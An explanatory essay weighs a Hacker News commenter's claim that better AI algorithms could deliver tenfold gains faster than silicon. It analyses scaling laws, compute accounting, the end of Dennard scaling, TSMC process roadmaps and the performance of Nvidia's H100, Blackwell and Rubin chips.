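# Algorithmic and hardware progress in AI: whether better algorithms can deliver tenfold gains as silicon improves more slowly

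## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems become cheaper and more capable in two ways. Chipmakers build hardware that does more arithmetic per second, and researchers find methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic. The two gains multiply, so a chip ten times as fast, running a method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic, does a hundred times as much useful work. A faster chip needs a design, a factory and a data centre before anyone benefits from it, while a better method may need little more than new code.

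In January 2025 investors began to worry about the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that by some accounts rivalled the best American ones, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company appeared to have built it with cheaper, less capable chips. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell. Meanwhile, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were debating Jeffrey Emanuel's essay "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock". Their thread had a milder title, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) used when he recommended the essay on 27 January.

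One commenter in the thread had worked in networking around 1990 and drew a parallel with internet video, where better compression had mattered more than faster lines. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that Nvidia sells for AI, would keep getting faster, the commenter wrote, but a tenfold improvement in performance per square centimetre of silicon would take "a hell of a long time". Vastly better algorithms for training and running models "may or may not be possible", and DeepSeek's work suggested that they might be. In any case "there's no physical limit preventing them from being discovered", and the disruption after such an invention "can be nearly immediate". That makes three premises:

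1. Tenfold gains in performance per area of silicon will take very long.
2. No physical limit prevents the discovery of much better algorithms.
3. Disruption can follow such a discovery almost immediately.

The commenter was writing in a thread about betting against Nvidia, and the implied conclusion is clear. Companies are buying chips because they assume AI will keep needing huge numbers of them, and a new idea could suddenly overturn that assumption.

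The premise about algorithms supports less than it first seems to. It is only that nothing in physics rules such algorithms out. It does not follow that one exists or, if one does, that anybody will find it in the next five years, or even the next fifty. The commenter concedes this by writing "may or may not". The word "physical" also makes the premise very easy to satisfy, because an algorithm is a procedure, and physics could hardly stop people from thinking of one. If anything rules out a much faster procedure, it is more likely to be a mathematical proof that every procedure of a given kind needs at least a certain number of steps.

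Another participant in the thread suspected that current models were like "bubble sort", and wondered what would happen once somebody invented their "quicksort". Both are methods of putting a list in order. To sort a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort needs fewer than 30 million on average. A better algorithm can therefore bring a much larger gain than a new generation of chips. But although a much faster method existed for sorting, the absence of a physical barrier doesn't show that one exists for language modelling.

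The premise about disruption describes only what could happen if someone makes the discovery. Combined with the premise about algorithms, it implies that a shock is possible at any time. An investor would also want to know how likely a shock is, but the argument lacks the necessary record of how often large algorithmic gains occur and how large they are. The comparison with silicon needs the same record, because "very long" describes a rate of progress that can be called slow only in comparison with another rate.

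### What the chips compute

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it for graphics, but it suits language models because nearly all of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, explains that the arithmetic needed to multiply two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, but the data the chip must move grows only with the square. Large multiplications therefore keep the arithmetic units busy, while many other programs leave them idle while data arrives.

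The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Many writers also use "FLOPs" to mean operations per second, but the textbook does not. The distinction matters here because better silicon increases the number of operations a chip can perform per second, while a better algorithm reduces the total number a job requires.

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called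 attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer's program runs the model forward over a stretch of text, checks the probability the model gave to each actual next token, works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Inference means using the finished model, which takes only the forward step and leaves the parameters fixed. The developer pays a large sum for training once per model, while inference adds a cost with every answer. The commenter had both in mind, and an algorithm that helps one may not help the other.

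A simple rule gives the size of a training job:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward step, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward step adds four more because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward step. One calculates how the error changes with the parameters, and the other calculates how it changes with the layer's inputs, a result the layer below uses in its own backward step. Inference has no backward step, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

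Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. EleutherAI, a research group, states in its version of the rule that computation equals the throughput of the hardware times the duration of the run, so dividing computation by throughput gives the training time. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 300,000 seconds, about three and a half days. Real models are far bigger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training it takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy the same GPU for 47 years, or a thousand of them for 17 days.

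The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in attention. In a typical transformer, this equals all the other computation when the number of tokens in the text is eight times the length of the list of numbers representing each token. If that list has about 8,000 numbers, the two are equal at about 64,000 tokens. For a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters, the rule counts only the parameters in use. This design is an example of how a change in method can reduce the computation needed without any change in the chips.

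### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers need a measure of the result to compare training methods. For pretraining, the first stage of training, they use the loss. They calculate it by running the model on text it has not seen, taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averaging these values. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were always 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The perplexities in these two examples are 4 and 2, as though the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

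Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and argued that progress on this task is key to understanding the advance of AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. An algorithm that cut the compute needed for that stage tenfold would therefore not change pretraining loss.

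A scaling law is a curve that relates loss to the resources spent. In their 2020 study Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that for well-chosen model sizes the loss followed

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little less than the small example above. The exponent matters most. Because it is so small, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by only 0.89. From one unit to ten, the loss goes from 2.66 to 2.37. The curve cannot continue forever, since it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but the team saw no sign of this in its data.

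The same flatness also makes small improvements in loss valuable. The team estimates that 22% more computation makes up for a 1% higher loss. A new method that lowered the loss by 11% with the same computation would match a tenfold increase in computing power.

Such a curve holds for a particular way of training. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and found the run with the lowest loss for each computation budget. Their results favored a different balance between model size and data than Kaplan's team had recommended, and they concluded that most large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. The curve therefore shows the lowest loss that known methods can reach with a given budget. The commenter's better algorithms could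 lower that loss, but the curve doesn't show by how much.

### Three meanings of "tenfold"

"Tenfold" can refer to a saving in computation, a better model at the same computation, or a saving in money. The first two are easiest to see on the curve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, represents a better method as a shift of the whole curve toward less computation. The following table applies a hypothetical tenfold shift to the 2020 scaling law. The loss values depend on the vocabulary, so they have no deeper meaning.

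| Training computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.11 |

A developer who is content with a loss of 2.37 can now use one unit of computation instead of ten. That factor of ten is the compute-equivalent gain, and it is the meaning of "tenfold gain" that best fits the commenter's comparison. The time a job takes is its number of operations divided by the speed of the hardware, so a developer with a fixed goal gains as much from an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations as from a chip that does ten times as many per second.

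A developer who keeps spending ten units gets a better model, with a loss of 2.11, which is 11% lower than before. The gain is counted as tenfold because the old method would have needed 100 units to reach the same loss. Researchers therefore say that the developer's effective compute, the actual computation multiplied by the gain, is 100. This conversion is simple because the table assumes the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI notes that a new method can also make the curve steeper, in which case a gain of ten in a large training run may be a gain of two or three in a small one. Epoch AI's estimates also cover what it calls software progress, which includes better training data, so a good deal of a measured tenfold gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

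Cost is only a loose measure of computation. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the shifting curve in dollars in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If a $10 million model solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, an innovation with a "compute multiplier" of two cuts the cost of that score to $5 million. He wrote that AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. But new generations of hardware shift the dollar curve too, so a fall in cost may come from better algorithms, better hardware or both. Prices are a further step removed, because they include the seller's margin and can fall through competition alone. Amodei's example of a tenfold drop is a drop in price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was priced at about a tenth of the original GPT-4, which was 15 months older and weaker on almost all benchmarks.

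The Hacker News thread shows how much these meanings can differ. One participant thought that DeepSeek had cut GPU use by 95%, a factor of 20, and another said its models cost a hundredth as much for comparable performance. A third asked people to specify what had become cheaper, and estimated a factor of about two for inference and between 10 and 30 for training.

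## Performance per area of silicon and why it grows slowly

Performance per area is the number of operations per second that a chip delivers per square millimetre of silicon. It depends on how many arithmetic units fit into the area, how many operations each unit does per clock cycle, and how fast the clock runs. A fair comparison between chips uses the same number format, because halving the bits per number usually doubles the operations per second.

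Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 132 clusters of arithmetic units. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) reports that each cluster completes 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and each step counts as two operations. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, that makes 989 trillion operations per second. The die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, covers 814 mm², so the H100 delivers about 1.2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre.

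### What smaller transistors used to deliver

Chips compute with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and for decades chipmakers raised performance per area mainly by shrinking them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the interval to two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. His original observation was about the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* dates the last fall in cost per transistor to 2011, so by that standard the trend has ended. Transistor density has kept rising since then, but more slowly.

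Moore's law covers the number of transistors, but not their speed or the power they use. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that part in 1974. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by a factor k:

- The transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
- It can switch k times as fast.
- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by k and voltage squared by k², so the energy falls by k³.
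- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so it falls by k³/k, or k².

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k reduces both its area and its power use by a factor of k², so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre. With k at about 1.4, each new generation fitted twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 1.4 times as fast, so performance per area rose 2.8-fold. At one generation every two years, a tenfold gain took less than five years.

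### What broke

Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below it. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes experimental IBM transistors in which this current changes tenfold for every 70 millivolts. Lowering their threshold by 140 millivolts would therefore make them leak a hundred times as much when idle. Shrinking the transistor does not remove this problem, so designers had to stop lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage with it. Chips ran at about 1.2 volts in the early 2000s. Under Dennard scaling they would now run at around 0.03 volts, but Intel measured the gains of its latest process at 0.75 volts.

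If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of k, while k² times as many transistors fit in each square millimetre. Power per area therefore rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation at a constant clock speed, and doubles if the clock speeds up by a factor of 1.4. Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

Heat now limits how much power designers can put through a chip. In *Another Giant Leap* (September 2025), Patel, Nishball and Chen saw no feasible way for a chip that Nvidia was planning to exceed one watt per square millimetre. They also noted that power-limited GPUs have great difficulty sustaining anything close to their rated speeds. The H100, rated at 700 watts (NVIDIA, 2022), already reached 0.86 watts per square millimetre, against 0.48 for its predecessor, the A100. These figures are slightly too high for the die itself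 because they include the power used by the memory beside it.

Better cooling can somewhat raise the limit on power per area. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, draws up to 2,300 watts (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Spread over two dies the size of the H100's, that would be 1.4 watts per square millimetre, although memory and other components use part of the power. To remove the heat, Nvidia puts a layer of liquid metal between the chip's heat spreader and the cold plate above it, and plates the spreader with gold to prevent corrosion.

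On-chip memory has also slowed gains in density. A standard memory cell stores one bit in six transistors, which engineers packed very tightly long ago, so rearrangements that make other circuits denser help it less. Its transistors also have to match one another closely, and random differences between them matter more as they get smaller. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, expected logic, the circuits that do the computing, to become much denser in the move from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, to Rubin's 3-nanometre process, but expected memory to shrink very little. If a chip's area is 70% logic and 30% memory, and a new process makes logic 60% denser but leaves memory unchanged, the whole chip becomes only 36% denser.

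This problem may now be easing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, has reached 37.4 megabits per square millimetre in a 2-nanometre test chip. Its A14 process, due in 2028, should reach 48, according to *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That 28% gain would slightly exceed the gain in logic.

A third limit is the size of the die. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle, and a standard machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², at once. Tirumala and Wong list Nvidia's largest dies at 815, 826 and 814 mm² in three successive generations. The reticle limit prevents chipmakers from making up for slow growth in performance per area with ever larger dies, though it does not reduce performance per area itself. Nvidia now joins two dies in one package instead, which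 doubles both the speed and the silicon area, so performance per area stays the same.

Finally, wafers, the discs of silicon that chipmakers cut into dies, are getting more expensive. IT之家 reports that prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027. If a new process fits 20% more transistors on a wafer that costs 20% more, the chips are denser but each transistor costs the same as before.

### TSMC's next steps

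Chipmakers introduce these improvements in steps called process nodes. Their names once referred to real dimensions, but "2 nanometres" is now only a label. In experimental transistors that Samsung presented in 2026, the gates that control the current are 42 nanometres apart.

TSMC's N2 node was due to enter volume production in late 2025. TSMC (2025) promised that N2's successor, A14, would offer over 20% more logic density, with up to 15% more speed or up to 30% less power. It has since given ranges of 10–15% for speed and 25–30% for power. A designer who takes the full gain in speed gets no saving in power. TSMC (2026) added two smaller steps to its roadmap, N2U and A13. The table also includes A16, a version of N2 for AI chips, with figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is an improved N2.

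| Process | Compared with | Gain in density | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 7–10% (whole chip) | 8–10% more | 15–20% less | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 2–3% (logic) | 3–4% more | 8–10% less | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | over 20% (logic) | 10–15% more | 25–30% less | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 6% less area | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

Tom's Hardware puts A14's density gain at 23% for logic and 20% for a whole chip. TSMC calculates the whole-chip figure for a mix of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals. Since logic and memory both improve by more than 20%, the analog circuits must hardly shrink.

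Logic density rises by a factor of about 1.3 over the roughly four years from N2 to A13. Under the old version of Moore's law, it would have risen by a factor of four.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin at the same format

Actual GPUs provide a separate test of the commenter's claim, but a fair comparison requires undoing several conventions in Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the figure above, because it assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed if half the values in a model are zero. Patel and colleagues say nobody uses sparsity, and give the ordinary, or dense, rate as 989.4 trillion.

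Blackwell, the 2024 generation, has two dies per GPU. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists a dense rate of 2,250 trillion operations per second for the B200, or 1,125 trillion per die. The version in Nvidia's GB200 system is faster. Nvidia's data sheet lists 360,000 trillion for 72 GPUs with sparsity, equivalent to a dense rate of 2,500 trillion per GPU, or 1,250 trillion per die. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* also lists 2,500 trillion per GPU. A Blackwell die is therefore 14% to 26% faster than an H100 die, depending on the product.

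Tirumala and Wong say only that Blackwell's two dies together cover more than 1,600 mm². If each die has the same area as the H100, performance per area also rises by 14% to 26%; if each is exactly 800 mm², it rises by 16% to 29%. Both generations use versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so denser silicon contributed little to the gain. The Next Platform (2024) thought Blackwell was bigger and hotter than it might have been because TSMC's 3-nanometre process was not ready.

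Nvidia advertised Blackwell at 20,000 trillion operations per second, about 20 times the H100's dense 16-bit rate. The Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The factor of 20 is the product of 2 for the second die, 4 for the smaller number format, 2 for sparsity and only 1.26 for the speed of each die.

Rubin, the 2026 generation, improved more. Nvidia rates it at 4,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion for each of its two compute dies. Nvidia's specifications do not include the dies' area, but Chu and colleagues describe them as reticle-sized, so the table assumes 814 mm² per die for both Blackwell and Rubin.

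| Die | Process | Dense 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | Per mm² | Dense 8-bit operations (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 0.38 | no 8-bit floating-point mode |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 989 | 1.2 | 1,979 |
| Blackwell, one die (2024) | 4 nm | 1,125–1,250 | 1.4–1.5 | 2,250–2,500 |
| Rubin, one die (2026) | 3 nm | 2,000 | 2.5 | 8,750 |

At 16 bits, Rubin has twice the performance per area of the H100 from four years earlier. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take about 13 years. At 8 bits, performance per area rose 4.4-fold, a pace that would bring a tenfold gain in about six years. The gains differ because Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Even when chips are compared at the same format, the measured gain therefore depends on which formats the designer favoured.

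Silicon accounts for only part of these gains. Rubin's connections to other chips sit on separate pieces of silicon, which Patel and colleagues expected to free perhaps 20–30% of the main die for computing. Including that extra area reduces Rubin's 16-bit gain over the GB200 from 1.6 times to between 1.2 and 1.3 times. Rubin also runs its clock 25% faster and draws much more power.

The jump from the A100 to the H100 had a similar mix of causes. Performance per area more than tripled in two years, although the number of transistors rose only from 54 billion to 80 billion. In its white paper, Nvidia attributes the increase to 22% more clusters, a design that let each cluster do twice as much work per clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. The power rating rose by 75%.

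These are peak rates, and real programs may gain less. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that a B200 had 1.56 times the mixed-precision throughput of an H200, which uses the same kind of die as the H100 with more memory. The B200 has two dies, so each delivered about 22% less than the H200's single die, whereas the peak ratings imply 14% more. This result probably understates what Blackwell can do, because the software for a new chip usually improves with time, but it is a good reason not to treat the ratings as measurements.

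### How long a tenfold gain takes

TSMC's figures allow a separate estimate that leaves out changes in chip design. Suppose every node brings 1.2 times the density and 1.15 times the speed. Performance per area then grows by 1.2 × 1.15, or 1.38, per node. The number of nodes needed for a tenfold gain is

ln 10 / ln 1.38 ≈ 7.1

In July 2026 TSMC expected mass production of A14 to begin in the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. That is nearly three years after N2 entered mass production. At this spacing, seven nodes would take about two decades.

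The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that chips can shed much more heat per unit area. TSMC's speed gain is for a given circuit at the same power, but each new node fits 20% more circuits into a square millimetre, so power per area would rise by 20% per node. After seven nodes it would be 3.6 times as high, and a chip that started at the H100's level would have to shed about three watts per square millimetre.

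A designer could keep power per area constant by giving up some of the speed gain. At the old speed, 1.2 times as many circuits using 30% less power each would need 0.84 times as much power per area. With the full 15% gain in speed, they would need 1.2 times as much. Power per area would stay constant at about 7% more speed. The table shows this case and three others.

| Assumed gain per node | Combined gain | Nodes to tenfold | Years at three per node |
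|---|---|---|---|
| Density 1.2, speed 1.15 | 1.38 | 7.1 | 21 |
| Density 1.2, speed 1.10 | 1.32 | 8.3 | 25 |
| Density 1.2, speed 1.07, constant power per area | 1.28 | 9.2 | 28 |
| Density 1.2 only | 1.20 | 12.6 | 38 |

The time between nodes is just as uncertain. TSMC now plans a new process for AI chips every two years, with A16 in 2027 and A12 in 2029. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. If TSMC kept to that schedule, seven nodes would take only 14 years. But the estimate also assumes that every future node will bring as large an improvement as A14, and the trend since the end of Dennard scaling gives little reason to expect that.

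The commenter was right about the silicon, since better manufacturing alone will probably need about two decades to deliver a tenfold gain, and possibly much longer. But "a hell of a long time" is too strong for finished chips, whose recent record points to a tenfold gain in six to 13 years. Much of that record comes from changes that Nvidia cannot repeat indefinitely. It can move the connections off the main die only once, it cannot use more than the whole die for arithmetic, and every increase in power makes cooling harder.

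### Backside power and stacked transistors

Chipmakers are working on two changes that could speed up progress. The first is backside power. In most chips, the power and signal wires share the front of the silicon. TSMC's A16 process moves the power wires to the back, which leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. At the VLSI Symposium, TSMC reported 8–10% more speed at the same power and 8–10% more density than N2P. Together, these gains raise performance per area by 17–21%, a little over half of what a full node brings on the generous assumptions above. Later processes can refine the technique, but the gain from moving the wires comes only once. Nvidia will reportedly be the first customer, with its Feynman GPUs.

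Chipmakers hope to increase density further by stacking transistors. Digital circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, would put one on top of the other. Constantin estimates that this kind of stacking can double density. If that doubling came on top of the usual gains, a tenfold improvement would arrive about two nodes, or six years, sooner.

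At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with three channels for each type, and Intel showed simple working circuits that ran on 0.3 to 1 volt. Nenni (2026) reports in *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* that TSMC has also built early versions. TSMC is not close to producing stacked transistors commercially, and its roadmap through 2029 contains only unstacked designs.

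Stacking also doesn't by itself reduce the power each transistor uses. Twice as many transistors on the same area, switching as often at the same voltage, would produce about twice the heat. Unless engineers also cut the energy per switch or cool the chip better, they would have to run the transistors more slowly or leave some idle, which would lose part of the gain in performance per area.

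## Hardware gains that do not come from denser silicon

The commenter measured chips by performance per square centimetre, but a company that runs AI models pays for whole systems and their electricity, so it cares about output per watt, per dollar and per rack (a cabinet of connected computers). All three can rise quickly while performance per area rises slowly, which is the main objection to the premise that tenfold hardware gains will take very long.

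### The Vera Rubin test

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and GB200 NVL72 is the corresponding rack of Blackwell GPUs. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company, published measurements of a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek's R1 model. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared these measurements with tests that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had run on Blackwell systems. By their comparison, Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as GB200 and 5 times as much per dollar.

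Each request in the test was a single exchange, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Performance per megawatt is output tokens per second divided by the power that all the GPUs and their supporting equipment need. For the cost comparison, SemiAnalysis used its own estimates of hardware, electricity and building costs, which came to $3.57 per GPU per hour for Rubin and $1.84 for GB200. The Rubin rack was a pre-production engineering sample. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's measurements, and they expected Rubin's results to improve as its software matured.

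The gain depends heavily on how fast each user receives tokens. A GPU can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them to generate a token for each of many users. Serving more users at once uses the hardware more efficiently, but each user waits longer for each token.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | The same, against GB200 with 2025 software | Rubin's output per dollar, against GB200 in July 2026 |
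|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times | under 3 times at low speeds | about 1.5 times |
| 150 | no figure | about 10 times | no figure |
| 200 | about 4 times | about 6 times | 3 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

The article's summary says the 5.4-fold and fivefold gains are relative to GB200, but its detailed results give them relative to GB300, a later version of Blackwell, at 300 tokens per second, a speed at which GB300 can barely run the model. The tenfold gain per megawatt that CoreWeave advertised comes from the middle of the range and from a comparison with Blackwell running year-old software. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of today's leading models. Most current use therefore belongs in the first row, where the gain is about twofold.

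Later results vary even more. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, Vera Rubin achieved up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 in the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry-wide test. For DeepSeek R1, NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second from 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 from 288 GB300 GPUs, so Rubin is 1.75 times as fast per GPU. NVIDIA has also claimed up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on a test of coding agents at 160 tokens per second. IT Brief reported that this result was awaiting review by SemiAnalysis. The largest multiples come from speeds close to the older system's limit, so they are a poor guide to the cost of ordinary work.

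### Where the speed comes from

Smaller number formats reduce the work of both arithmetic and data movement. Multiplier circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of bits because, as in long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gives 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 3,495 square micrometres for a 32-bit integer multiplier, against 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres for an 8-bit one. The 8-bit multiplier therefore needs about a fifteenth of the energy and a twelfth of the area. The saving for a whole chip is smaller, because much of the chip does other things.

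Specialised matrix units reduce the share of a GPU's energy that goes to overhead. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the inputs, which Dally estimates takes 30 picojoules in an older manufacturing process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add needs only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead uses about 95% of the energy. A matrix instruction does many multiply-and-adds at once, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead falls to around a fifth of the total.

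When Nvidia puts two dies in one package, any benefit beyond the extra silicon comes from the connection between them. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) lists the link between Blackwell's two dies at 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the speed of each GPU's link to the rest of its rack. Software can therefore treat the two dies as one GPU.

Memory matters most when a system serves few users at high speed. The arithmetic units then finish quickly and sit idle until the next parameters arrive. Rubin's memory delivers 2.8 times as much data per second as GB300's, which helps explain why Rubin's lead widens at higher speeds. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. In Dally's figures, reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7.

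Fast links let the GPUs in a rack work as one machine. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token uses only some of the model's parts, called experts. An operator can place different experts on different GPUs. With more GPUs, each one stores and reads fewer experts and can use them for more people's tokens. But the GPUs must constantly exchange intermediate results, which is practical only if the links between them are very fast.

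SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* comes close to isolating this effect. Both systems used Blackwell chips, but one connected 72 GPUs and the other eight. At 125 tokens per second per user, the larger system produced 4,130 tokens per second per GPU and the smaller one 941. That is a 4.4-fold gain, although Nvidia's ratings for the two GPUs differ by only 11%. This is the best evidence for the objection, because better wiring raised output per area of silicon severalfold without a new manufacturing process. However, the larger system's advantage is greatest at this speed.

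Better software also speeds up existing chips. Dally's 2023 slides show that software improvements made A100 GPUs up to 2.5 times faster in training tests. Any comparison between two generations of hardware therefore partly reflects improvements in software.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the gains over a longer period into separate factors. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations per second on inference, and the H100 could do 4,000 trillion. The 2024 version of the analysis adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion. Because the factors multiply, the table uses logarithms to show each one's share of the gain from the K20X to the H100.

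| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share of that gain | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 40% | 32 times |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix operations | 12.5 times | 37% | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 13% | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% | 2 times |
| Die size (two dies instead of one) | none | none | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 100% | 4,800 times, which Dally rounds to 5,000 |

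Going from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one contributed only a factor of 2.5. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the 2023 talk, contrasts this with the previous generation, when engineers could mostly rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster. The figure probably understates the process's contribution, since denser chips also gave designers room for larger matrix units. Even so, someone in 2012 who looked only at manufacturing would have missed nearly all of the coming gain.

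The thousandfold figure overstates the gain, however, because it compares 32-bit numbers on the old chip with 8-bit numbers on the new one and includes the sparsity feature, which hardly anyone used. Without sparsity the gain is 500-fold, and without the smaller formats as well it is about 31-fold. The step to the B200 also relied on more power. Dally estimates that efficiency rose 1,250-fold from 2012 to 2024, a quarter of the gain in speed.

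### Which gains can be repeated

Nvidia's chips went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. If each again doubled the speed, the two together would bring a fourfold speedup, but developers would have to build useful models from numbers that can take only two values. Rubin has a 3-bit format for storing parameters, but its matrix units convert each 3-bit code into an 8-bit number before multiplying. The format therefore saves memory and data movement but does not speed up the arithmetic.

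Matrix units have little room to improve, because overhead is already down to between 16% and 22% of the energy used for arithmetic. Removing all of it would make an operation at most 1.2 times as efficient. Extra dies can keep adding speed, but each one adds cost and heat. Memory and links have more room to improve, and Rubin doubles the capacity of the rack's internal network, from 130 to 260 terabytes per second. But faster memory helps only until the arithmetic units are always busy, after which further gains require more arithmetic capacity.

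Engineers can also trade speed for energy efficiency. Dally describes an experimental chip that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when running at 0.46 volts with half the input values set to zero. Its clock speed ranged from 152 MHz at low voltage to 1,760 MHz at high voltage, so at its most efficient setting each square millimetre did less than a tenth as much work per second as at its fastest.

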